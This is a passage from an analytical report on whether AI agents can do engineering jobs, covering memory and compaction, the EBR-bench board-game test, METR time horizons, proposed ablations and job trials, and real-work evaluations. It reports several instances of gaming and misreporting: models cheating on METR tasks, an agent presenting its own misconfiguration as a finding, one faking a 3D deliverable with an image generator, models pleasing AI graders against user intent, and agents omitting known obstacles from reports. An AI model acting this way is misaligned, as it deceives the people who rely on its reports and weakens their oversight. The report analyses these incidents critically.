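The agent can read exactly what happened in March if its whole history still fits in its context. But the largest contexts hold about a million tokens, and an agent would usually exceed that long before September. The harness then replaces older text with a summary, a process called compaction. A summary of six months' work might not include one bank's refunds.

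The agent could instead write the reason in a notes file and read it before later tasks. This works only if the agent predicts in March that the reason will matter later. Someone also has to correct the note if the bank fixes its system, or the agent will keep a check that is no longer needed.

With retrieval, software stores old messages and command output for the agent to search. The agent doesn't have to identify in March what will be important later, but in September it has to recognize that the check may have a history and look for it before deleting the check. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra describes an experimental feature of this kind in its coding tool, Codex, which lets the model find an old request or test result even if it never made a note of it. This should help with forgotten facts, but learning a lesson from an old test result is harder than finding it.

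Context, notes and retrieval give the model more to read but leave its weights unchanged. The remaining option is to update the weights by training the model on its own work. This could make the agent more careful about odd-looking code everywhere, without looking anything up. But one incident is very little training data, and an update can damage other skills. The model's developer also has to keep a separate version for each employer or find a way to combine lessons from different employers without revealing private information.

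Patel describes researcher Beren Millidge's suggestion that specialised agents could do jobs, then send what they learn back to a central model for training in batches. Patel expects diminishing returns, with the first thousand agents in an occupation each discovering a lot and the millionth rarely seeing anything new.

How an agent keeps its memory can greatly affect its performance, even when the model stays the same. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules a player has to discover. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness that ARC Prize uses to compare models. It scored 99.9% with one that preserved its hidden reasoning between calls, according to R&D World. In a run with the second harness, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed. Astra can learn the rules of a small new world quickly when its reasoning stays available, but an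 engineering job requires it to keep what it learns for months.

### Learning a board game

Epoch AI's EBR-bench tested learning over a longer period with Earthborne Rangers, a board game in which players explore a wilderness and complete objectives. The game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it, and it consists almost entirely of text on cards. The test covers the first five days of the game's story, which take an experienced person 2 to 4 hours.

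Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) tested whether models improve when they play one segment of a board game repeatedly. Each model had the rules, a card database and a map, and could keep notes. At first, each played 10 or 30 games, and only the last fifth counted, so it was free to experiment before then. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no clear improvement over 30 games, and all scored far below an expert, who completed 20 of the 21 objectives. Newer models did better than those from a year earlier, but only because they started at a higher level.

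The models repeatedly made the basic mistake of pursuing objectives without first dealing with the creatures that were causing "fatigue", which removes cards from the player's deck. The day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round to fatigue and gets about 15 rounds a day. Random play loses 3.5 cards a round. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 and got fewer than 8 rounds a day. They also tried few of the possible decks, although the best deck might score twice as much as the worst.

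The models completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives when Epoch AI gave them an experienced player's advice. So poor notes were only part of the problem, and the models also had trouble using good ones. A later guide with more specific instructions helped more.

Epoch AI has since improved the test. To measure learning, it compares a model's better score from two games played after eight practice games with its better score from two games played without practice. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, practice had about zero effect or lowered scores in July. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 5 more objectives with practice in one setting, and other leading models gained 2 to 3.

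These gains are real progress, but they are hard to interpret precisely. Changing when the harness summarises old text raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points, or nearly 3 objectives, which is as much as most of the newer models gained from practice. An outside audit found that agents filled their notes with anecdotes instead of strategy and left contradictions in them. Epoch AI chose not to make agents tidy their notes, because it wanted to measure whether they would do it themselves. A harness that required tidying might get better results.

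High scores aren't always a sign of learning either. Epoch AI reported in October that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in over half of its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card. The best human player used the same card, so this was a legitimate strategy. But the card let players avoid much of the fatigue and travel that the test was meant to include, and Epoch AI has now banned it.

Thirteen people also completed the test under similar conditions. The newest models now score above the median person on average and occasionally match the best. It is harder to compare how much people and models learn, because Epoch AI measured a person's progress from their first two games to their last two, and people knew that their early games didn't count.

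The results from ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* are more encouraging. Agents work for at least 12 hours on each of its 134 tasks, some of which are in software engineering, and receive detailed feedback. Average performance follows an S-shaped curve very closely, and the speed of improvement has doubled about every three months across generations of models. However, an agent can improve on one task by trying many solutions and keeping the best, without learning anything it could use on the next task. In EBR-bench, by contrast, the agent has to carry what it learned in one game into another.

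EBR-bench still covers only a short period. Ten games would take an experienced person 20 to 40 hours, or up to about a week of full-time work. Epoch AI tried 18 games but stopped because the extra practice cost a lot and made little difference.

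## What benchmarks, time horizons and job trials can prove

An observation supports the argument for scaling environments only if it is more likely when the argument is right than when it is wrong. Much of the popular evidence does badly on this test. For example, supporters and most sceptics both expect models to get very high scores on coding benchmarks, but the sceptics doubt that agents can do the rest of the job.

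### When a result counts as evidence

Suppose someone thinks the argument is as likely to be right as wrong, and then a model saturates a public benchmark, which means that it gets nearly every task right. Suppose also that the chance of this happening by now was 0.9 if the argument is right and 0.8 if it is wrong. (All the likelihoods here are invented.) By Bayes' rule, the person should now give the argument a probability of

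0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%

Suppose instead that an agent passes a trial in a real job, at a company whose code it has never seen. If the chance of passing was 0.6 assuming the argument is right and 0.1 assuming it is wrong, the probability that the argument is right rises from 50% to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%.

| Observation | Chance if right | Chance if wrong | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
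| Benchmark saturated | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% |
| Benchmark not saturated | 0.1 | 0.2 | 33% |
| Job trial passed | 0.6 | 0.1 | 86% |
| Job trial failed | 0.4 | 0.9 | 31% |

The 0.8 is high because a model can saturate a benchmark without being able to do the job. It may have memorized the original fixes, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified suggested, or be good only at the kind of task the benchmark contains. In November 2026, the top two models on Epoch AI's capability index both did real work that fell short of its standard for an employee.

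Adding more benchmarks provides less evidence than it seems to, because the same training produces all the results. After the first few, the rest are nearly certain whether or not the argument is right. Ten results like the first one would raise the probability to 76% if they were independent, but the actual increase is smaller.

The 0.1 for the job trial is the most doubtful estimate. It is the chance that an agent would pass even if scaling environments with current methods is not enough, for example because its developer had invented a better training method. If that chance is really 0.4, the probability that scaling is enough rises only to 60% after a passed trial. A trial can show that an agent does the job, but testing whether scaling was enough also requires finding out how the agent was trained.

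### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR's time horizon is more informative than a benchmark percentage because it is expressed in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the agent works, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

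METR begins with a set of tasks, each with written instructions and a program that scores the result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) analyses one version of the set, Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks in 79 families. A typical task is to implement a function or train a classifier.

Skilled professionals then attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, usually with about four attempts per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people succeed in 1, 2 and 4 hours, the task counts as a 2-hour task. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid measurement, often because too few people succeeded, and uses an expert's value instead.

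Next, METR chooses a harness for the model and adjusts it on a small, separate set of tasks. It then runs the model six times on each task in the main set. Human reviewers and software look for cheating. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says the whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

The last step is to fit a curve to the results. Let *p* be the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. The usual formula is

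ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where α depends on the model's ability and β on how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. At 50% success the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80% it is ln 4, or about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β), which is always shorter.

Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.41. On the same curve, its horizon would be about 18 minutes at 90% success and 19 seconds at 99%. Both figures are extrapolations, and METR does not publish 99% horizons. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would ruin the result, because even a perfect model could not reach 99% if 2% of the tasks were impossible.

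An agent with a 50% success rate may still succeed every time at some tasks and fail every time at others. According to METR, on tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who could tell the tasks it always completes from those it always fails would find the agent much more useful than its average success rate suggests.

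### The latest values

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

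Opus 4.6 has twice the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.2 but nearly the same 80% time horizon. Someone who needs reliable work would therefore see little progress between the two models, even though the well-known chart of 50% horizons shows a doubling. The confidence intervals are wide, so both comparisons are uncertain.

The highest time horizon on METR's page is "at least 16 hours", for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person 8 hours or more. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and very few remain when a model solves most of the long ones. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) links the very wide confidence interval for Opus 4.6 to this problem.

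Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replies that the tasks are exhausted only at a 50% success standard and leave plenty of room at 80% or 95%. He is right that the 80% horizon can still be measured for these models. Naam puts it at about 4 hours for Mythos Preview, a large advance on Opus 4.6. METR has found similar rates of growth at 50% and 80%, so a stricter standard delays the milestones, but there is less evidence that it slows the trend.

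The estimates also depend on which tasks METR uses. When METR (2026) moved to Time Horizon 1.1 in January, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 for the same models.

Cheating can affect time-horizon estimates even more. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider the figures robust.

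On 20 November, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added more open-ended tasks and some that should take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that needed judgment. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

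Someone who doubts the grading premise would predict this pattern, but so would a supporter if companies had built few environments for those kinds of judgment. If companies train models heavily on graded judgment tasks and the models still can't design a useful evaluation, the supporter's explanation becomes much less likely.

### From twelve hours to a working month

A full-time job of 2,000 hours a year comes to about 167 hours a month. Starting from the 12-hour horizon of Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the number of doublings needed to reach a working month is

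log₂(167 / 12) ≈ 3.8

That takes about 15 months, until May 2027, if the horizon keeps doubling every four months as it has recently. At the seven-month doubling time of METR's original series, it takes about 27 months, until May 2028.

The starting point adds at least as much uncertainty as the pace. With a doubling time of four months, the lower end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 gives a date of October 2027, and the upper end gives August 2026, which has already passed. On the most generous count of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, a model passed the milestone by June 2026. At 80% success, the starting point is 70 minutes, so reaching a one-month horizon takes about 7.2 doublings, which would happen by mid-2028 at the faster pace and by spring 2030 at the slower one.

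| Starting point | Doublings | Four-month doubling | Seven-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours (50% success) | 3.8 | 15 months | 27 months |
| 70 minutes (80% success) | 7.2 | 29 months | 50 months |

All these dates assume that each doubling is about as hard as the last. Nguyen and Fithian found that this isn't true even within METR's data. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Their curve is close to straight above that range, which gives the extrapolation some support, but there is very little data beyond 16 hours. They also point out that METR's statistical model doesn't use release dates. The exponential growth is therefore an observed pattern, and the method doesn't guarantee that it will continue.

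A model with a measured horizon of a month might still be unable to do an engineer's job. METR's human testers, like new contractors, have never seen the project before, while an employee already knows the code. Naam cites estimates that an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times as fast. At that speed, a month-long task (167 hours) on METR's scale could take the engineer the agent is supposed to replace about two days.

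METR's tasks also leave out much of what makes a job difficult. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists differences that METR acknowledged in its original paper: software scores every task, no task requires working with other agents, few involve scarce resources, and few punish mistakes severely. Witkin concludes that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. This goes too far, because an agent that couldn't finish a well-specified two-day task would certainly fail as an engineer. Failing the benchmark is therefore much stronger evidence that an agent can't do the job than passing is evidence that it can.

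A month of employment is also less coherent than a long task. METR counts only coherent tasks that nobody can easily split up, so a thousand separate one-hour problems still count as one-hour tasks. An engineer's month usually contains one or two coherent projects plus dozens of interruptions, such as a question from support or a colleague's change that needs review by noon. Part of the difficulty is remembering the project through the interruptions and deciding which ones can wait. A single task with a prompt and a grader doesn't test this well.

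Horizons are much shorter on the real work of AI companies. Naam puts the 80% horizon inside OpenAI at about 16 minutes. So a month-long horizon on METR's tasks would be fairly likely even if the argument for scaling environments is wrong. To use invented numbers, if that result had a 90% chance when the argument is right and a 60% chance when it is wrong, seeing it would raise someone's confidence in the argument from 50% to 60%.

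### Where a gain came from

A better score doesn't show that scaling the environments caused the improvement. Between one model and the next, a company may also change the pretraining, the amount of reasoning before each action and the harness.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released measurements of how well successive models predict text after pretraining alone. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little on this measure. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and the move to reasoning models. Pretraining has improved again since GPT-5.3, with a huge gain by GPT-6.2.

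If this is right, the earlier gains support the view that training after pretraining can achieve a great deal, though this training includes mathematics problems and learning to reason at length as well as work in environments. The gains since GPT-5.3 are harder to attribute because pretraining and the later stages improved together. The measurements also have weaknesses, since models that split text into tokens differently get different scores, and OpenAI admits it used a small amount of test data. Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, but Zvi doubts this.

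Reasoning for longer also raises scores without any change to the model. One way to separate this effect from improvements in the model itself is to stop the model from writing out its reasoning before it answers. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's 50% horizon under that restriction at roughly 15 to 40 minutes. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning.) The same researchers had predicted from data up to April 2026 that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. Astra therefore got much better at tasks without extended reasoning, but pretraining, environments or both could explain the improvement. The tasks also differ from METR's, so subtracting this figure from a METR horizon wouldn't show how much reasoning adds.

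The harness can matter just as much, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Marcus thinks much of the recent progress in coding comes from tools such as code interpreters, from verification and from better harnesses. METR's measurements can't show whether this is right, because METR chooses a suitable harness for each model. That is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but the results combine improvements in the harness with improvements in the model.

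### An experiment to isolate environments

The best way to measure the effect of environments is an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a system and holds the rest fixed. A company would train copies of the same pretrained model on different collections of environments, using the same algorithm, computing power and care in tuning. It would then test every copy in the same harness with the same token limit per task. The tests should use private code and include duties missing from all the collections.

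Training copies of the model on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 environments, as suggested earlier for the supply premise, would show whether quantity helps. To separate quantity from variety, the company could train another copy on 100,000 bug-fixing environments and compare it with one whose environments also include outages, code reviews and customer conversations. It should repeat each run at least once with a different random seed, because two runs with the same settings can end up several points apart.

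When every copy of the model trains with the same computing power, one with 100 times as many environments gets only a hundredth of the practice on each. A company that bought that many environments would normally pay for more training as well, so a second set of runs should increase computing power along with the number of environments. If scores rise only in the second set, the company needs to pay for both the extra environments and the extra training.

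Environments may also work better with a stronger pretrained model. Suppose a company trains an old and a new model on an old and a new collection and gets these invented success rates in a job-like test:

| | Old environments | New environments |
|---|---|---|
| Old pretrained model | 30% | 40% |
| New pretrained model | 40% | 65% |

Changing both the model and the environments raises the success rate by 35 points. The new environments add 10 points to the old model and 25 to the new one, so there is no single correct way to divide the gain between the two changes. A company that published only the success rates before and after both changes could credit either one with most of the improvement.

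The experiment would be expensive but affordable. Erdil and colleagues estimate that compute costs $480 per task per run, so one run on 100,000 tasks would cost $48 million and four would cost $192 million, though their estimate may be several times too high. However, only a few companies have suitable models and environments, and they have commercial reasons to keep the results private.

### A job trial that would settle more

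A convincing trial would put an agent in an ordinary engineering position and compare it with people in similar positions. It could run for six months at ten companies. Each company would have a working product, customers and a backlog, and its code would never have been public or sold for training. The agent's developer would freeze the model before learning which companies will take part, so the developer couldn't build environments tailored to them.

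Each company fills two similar positions, one with the agent and one with a newly hired engineer, and randomly gives each assignment to one of them. Both receive the same documents and introduction and communicate only in writing, through accounts that don't reveal which one is the AI. Colleagues know that one of the two is an AI and have agreed to take part. The assignments should include some that begin as a vague complaint, some that change halfway through and, if the company is willing, some of the night-time emergencies.

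Reviewers accept or reject the work without being told who did it. They may recognise the agent by its style or by how fast it replies, so the organisers should delay its messages to a plausible human speed and ask reviewers to guess who wrote each change. If most guesses are right, the blinding has failed, and reviewers at other companies could judge copies of the changes with the messages removed.

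The organisers also log every minute that anyone spends helping, checking or correcting the agent or the engineer. Without this record, a colleague could do the hardest part of the agent's job unnoticed. The cost of each side should include salaries or computing, preparation, supervision and the repair of mistakes, as the definition of a remote software engineer requires. Failed and discarded attempts also count towards the cost, because agents sometimes get far more attempts than a person does.

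Some design mistakes won't appear within six months. In the last few weeks of the trial, the organisers could give new engineers the same changes to make in code written by the agent and in code written by the human employee. If the changes take twice as long in the agent's code, its accepted work was worse than it looked. This test only partly substitutes for the full year in the definition.

The ten engineers would cost about $1.5 million at $300,000 a year each, and the companies would get useful work in return. That is far less than the $1 billion that Anthropic reportedly considered spending on environments. Finding ten companies willing to give an agent real responsibilities would probably be harder than paying for the trial.

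### What a clean record leaves open

Suppose one agent in the trial completes 60 assignments, each worth about two days of human work, without a serious failure. If its true failure rate were 5% per assignment, the chance of such a record would be

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6%

Half a year of work without a serious failure is too little evidence that one agent is reliable. At 120 assignments a year, that record covers only 60 assignments, which by the usual 95% standard rules out only failure rates above about 4.9%. An agent with that rate would cause about six serious failures a year, and four outages a year would be enough to disqualify it.

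Splitting the work into smaller assignments doesn't help, because the record still covers only six months. Ten agents with clean records would give much stronger evidence. If they completed 600 assignments between them, the upper limit on the failure rate would fall to about 0.5% per assignment, or 0.6 failures a year for each agent.

But this calculation is valid only if failures are independent, and ten copies of one model may share a weakness that none of the ten companies exposed. For example, they might all mishandle a leap day or the same unusual database error. Using companies with very different products helps. It also helps to count less serious problems, such as changes that colleagues had to reverse and dangerous mistakes that reviewers caught in time, because these are common enough to compare between agents and people within six months.

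A failed trial would be weaker evidence than a passed one. The agent might fail because its harness lacked access to a tool, or because its training had never included emergencies. Supporters could fairly reply that the agent needs more training environments, but they should say in advance how many more and how much improvement they expect.

### Evidence for each premise

The table lists observations that would be strong evidence for or against a premise. The last column lists results that people may mistake for such evidence.

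| Premise | Would count for it | Would count against it | Says little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Training on tasks of 1,000 turns or more raises success on new tasks of that length, with the base model and harness fixed | Success stops rising on long tasks, even though the tasks are sound and the model sometimes solves them | Higher scores on 50-turn bug fixes |
| Grading | Work that scores higher in training is also accepted more often by blinded reviewers and is easier to change later | Training scores keep rising while acceptance stays flat or later changes take longer | A grader that agrees with people before training begins |
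| Supply | New environments for all the main duties keep improving the strongest models at an affordable cost | Each further gain needs many more expert hours, or new tasks stop helping strong models | The number of environments a company owns |
| Transfer | An agent never trained on outages handles them well at an unfamiliar company | Gains disappear whenever the duty or the company is missing from training | Success in new repositories that were in the pretraining text |
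| The whole argument | An agent passes the job trial, and ablations trace its ability to environments | Agents pass only after a new learning method, or many more environments leave trial results unchanged | A saturated benchmark or a month-long time horizon |

The test in the transfer row is probably the cheapest to run. An AI company that already trains agents on many duties could train one copy of a model on all of them and another on all but one, then compare the two on the omitted duty at an unfamiliar company. If the copies do about equally well, the AI company can leave many rare duties out of its training. If the copy that wasn't trained on the duty does no better than a model with no environment training, the AI company has to build environments for each duty.

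## How current agents do at real work

Nobody seems to have run the six-month job trial yet. The closest evidence comes from an employer that gave agents its own work, freelance projects that a professional had already completed, and records of what software teams produce with AI. As of late 2026, the best agents complete most well-specified coding tasks but usually fall short when they must also decide what a good result would be.

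### An employer's own tasks

Epoch AI has tested twice whether agents could replace its staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first test, run in October. Researchers gave six leading models 11 tasks drawn from the organisation's work in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and research design. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. Each had one attempt at each task, with no human help. Epoch AI graded the results by hand against its standards for human work. Of these kinds of work, only building interactive data tools is clearly software engineering.

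In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra roughly tied for first place, with work that met 65% of the rubric items on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to an AI agent. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work if a person had submitted it.

Agents can therefore meet most of the items in a rubric without completing any task. Suppose a task has 20 rubric items and an agent has the same independent chance of meeting each one.

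| Chance of meeting each item | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Real rubric items are not independent, so the true figures would be less extreme. But an employer might still notice little benefit while agents improve from 65% to 90%, and then hand over a great deal of work as they approach 99%. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a benchmark of 122 professional tasks, shows a similar gap between partial and complete success. The leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scores 77.4% overall but passes only 45.9% of the tasks.

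Agents did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but produced a graph too crowded to read easily. A human designer given the same task drew a simple chart.

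Epoch AI removed one task, making basic charts, from the test because agents had already mastered it. Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on its first try, so Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing the task was sensible, but it means the 65% average excludes something agents can do. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that agents master, the average could stay low while agents take over more of the work.

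*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on those two models and four others. None of the six met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, although two of them led Epoch's general index of AI capability.

This test is harsh because the agent can't ask questions or revise a first draft, as a human employee could. It is also too easy, because an agent can do well by building a good data tool without showing that it can maintain the tool for a year or repair it when the data source changes. With only 11 tasks at one research organisation, a few unusual ones could change the average a lot.

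### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index covers far more projects, although most of them are further from software engineering. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. The projects include web apps and data analysis, but also architecture, animation, audio and jewellery design. Human evaluators compare each agent's work with a paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent did at least as well.

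At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had a rate of 2.5%, and the worst had a rate of 0.8% (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). By mid-2026, the best rate was 15.8% (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*).

| Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus, at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
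| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The three newest models in the table were tested under generous conditions. Each could work on a project for up to 24 hours and use more than 30 professional applications. A second agent criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the model revised it until the critic accepted it or the budget of $50 per project ($150 for Fable 5) ran out.

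If Fable 5 had spent its full budget on every project, 240 attempts would have cost $36,000, or about $950 for each of the 38 good results. A freelancer cost $600 on average. Fable 5's actual cost was lower, because the Center for AI Safety set the budget high enough that most projects wouldn't use all of it, but a client would also have to find out which results are good.

An AI judge doesn't yet evaluate agents' work well. The Center for AI Safety built one that could open and inspect the files, and adjusted it to match human ratings of earlier models. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people accepted 6.25%, so people rejected at least 65% of the work it accepted. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it is useful for comparing them.

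In one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and deliver a 3D model and realistic pictures of it. Its 3D model was crude and malformed, so it made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. A judge that looks only at the picture would reward this deception.

The index also shows why a time horizon may not apply to a whole job. On these projects, agents do no worse on work that takes people longer. They can finish hours of coding in minutes but can't yet transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly. Engineers rarely transcribe music or animate advertisements, so the 15.8% probably understates how much of their work agents can do.

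### When someone else specifies the work

Agents do very well when the assignment is clear. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a widely used tool for building websites, tested 17 models on 21 coding tasks. Fable 5.1 tried each task three times and succeeded in 58 of 63 runs. It solved 20 of the tasks at least once, and the remaining task accounted for three of its five failures. The typical run took about five minutes and cost about $1.20. Its predecessor, Fable 5, cost almost twice as much and had one fewer success.

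In 2025, OpenAI's GDPval benchmark had experts compare work by models and human professionals without knowing which was which. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that the experts usually preferred the work of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in software development. But the models were given the brief, the data and the requirements. They seemed to do worse in occupations where people have to work out what a client wants or build relationships over time. In February 2026, Epoch AI described the tasks in such benchmarks as "too self-contained to indicate full automation".

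Shadow evaluations make the agent do more of the thinking. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions that human researchers had already studied but not yet published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. In two case studies, agents running on Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and most engineers don't write research papers. The results are still relevant because engineers, like researchers, often have to decide which approach is worth pursuing.

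AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* describes a trial in which an agent built an iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. Few coding tests include releasing a product. Development and submission cost only $25. The agent used most of its tokens to check the app's status, which a person would do by occasionally glancing at a web page. Releasing one new app doesn't show that the agent can maintain an app that customers already depend on.

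The newest models are not better at everything. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first overall on GDPx, a new set of 206 tasks from 11 fields, but *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) calls it bad at software engineering. By contrast, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that the model writes cleaner code.

Users' complaints may help to explain the disagreement. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. He also thinks it is good at pleasing AI graders in ways that don't match the user's intent. The evidence is only his impressions and those he collected from other people, but a model like this could do well on tests and still be frustrating to work with.

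OpenAI found in its own safety tests that its two new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra "to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" (quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Like tickets wrongly marked as finished, these omissions make an agent's reports hard to trust, so a manager has to check all of its work.

### More code, but not as much more software

Many engineers now work with agents, and records of their output show what happens when code becomes much easier to produce. He et al. (2026) found that pull requests rose to 2.09 times their baseline among 802 developers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Both studies looked at people working with AI, so they don't test whether an agent could replace an engineer.

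The simplest explanation for the difference between code and releases is that coding is only part of the work. Let *s* be coding's share of the time it takes to produce a release, and suppose that coding becomes 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. If releases rise to 1.3 times their old rate, then

1 / (1 − s + s / 2.8) = 1.3

which gives an *s* of about 0.36, close to the 40% in the earlier example of an engineer's week. This calculation assumes that coding activity measures coding speed, which is doubtful. An agent that makes five small changes where a person would make one is more active, but not necessarily faster.

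Code can also pile up in review. Suppose a team writes 10 changes a week and has time to review 12. With AI, it writes 21 a week but can still review only 12. Finished work rises by 20% while submitted work more than doubles, and after ten weeks 90 changes are waiting. The team could let agents do the reviews too, but only if it trusts them to catch problems. METR's study of maintainers found that many patches that pass the tests aren't good enough to merge.

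Some of the extra code may also be worth less. When a feature takes ten minutes to code instead of a day, people have less reason to avoid doubtful ones, and they may try several versions and throw most of them away. That can be a good use of AI, because it helps them find a better design, but it increases the amount of code without producing more releases.

Poor work also wastes other people's time. In a 2025 survey that Jones cites, 40% of 1,150 American workers said that in the previous month they had received low-quality AI-generated work that they or a colleague then had to redo. The organisations behind the survey put the loss at $9 million a year for a workforce of 10,000, or $900 per worker. If a careless change saves its author an hour but adds an hour to the review, the team is no faster, even though productivity measured by the number of changes goes up.

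But the number of releases is an imperfect measure too. A team that releases once a month may put three times as much into each release without releasing more often. A team can also release more often without giving customers anything they want. A better measure would be how much useful work customers get per hour of the team's time, including time spent on repairs.

Whether scaling environments would speed up the rest of the work depends on why it hasn't become faster. New environments could help if agents have had little practice at reviewing, planning and operating software. But if customers take weeks to decide what they want, even a perfect engineer would have to wait for them.

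### What AI companies report about themselves

AI companies report some of the highest levels of automation in their own work. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September, Anthropic said Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

Both figures are self-reported, and they measure different things. A model can write nearly all of a program while a person decides what the program is for, as the port of Bun showed. The 26% is therefore more relevant to whether AI can do a whole job, but it still includes work done under human supervision. It is also harder to check, because it depends on someone's judgment of who led a project rather than on a count of merged code.

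Anthropic used its own models to make those judgments, which is a reason for caution because the Center for AI Safety's judge accepted the newest models' work two to three times as often as people did. That error was on freelance work such as design and video, and Anthropic's ratings may be more accurate. Outside engineers could check them by rating a random sample of the same projects without seeing the models' ratings.

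OpenAI's figures for its "automated research intern" are less favorable. People intervened in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so agents finished fewer than half of the successes alone, and an even smaller share of all attempts. For example, if 60% of such tasks succeeded, agents would have completed fewer than 30% of them without help. However, the figure counts any help as an intervention, whether a person answered one question or took over the work.

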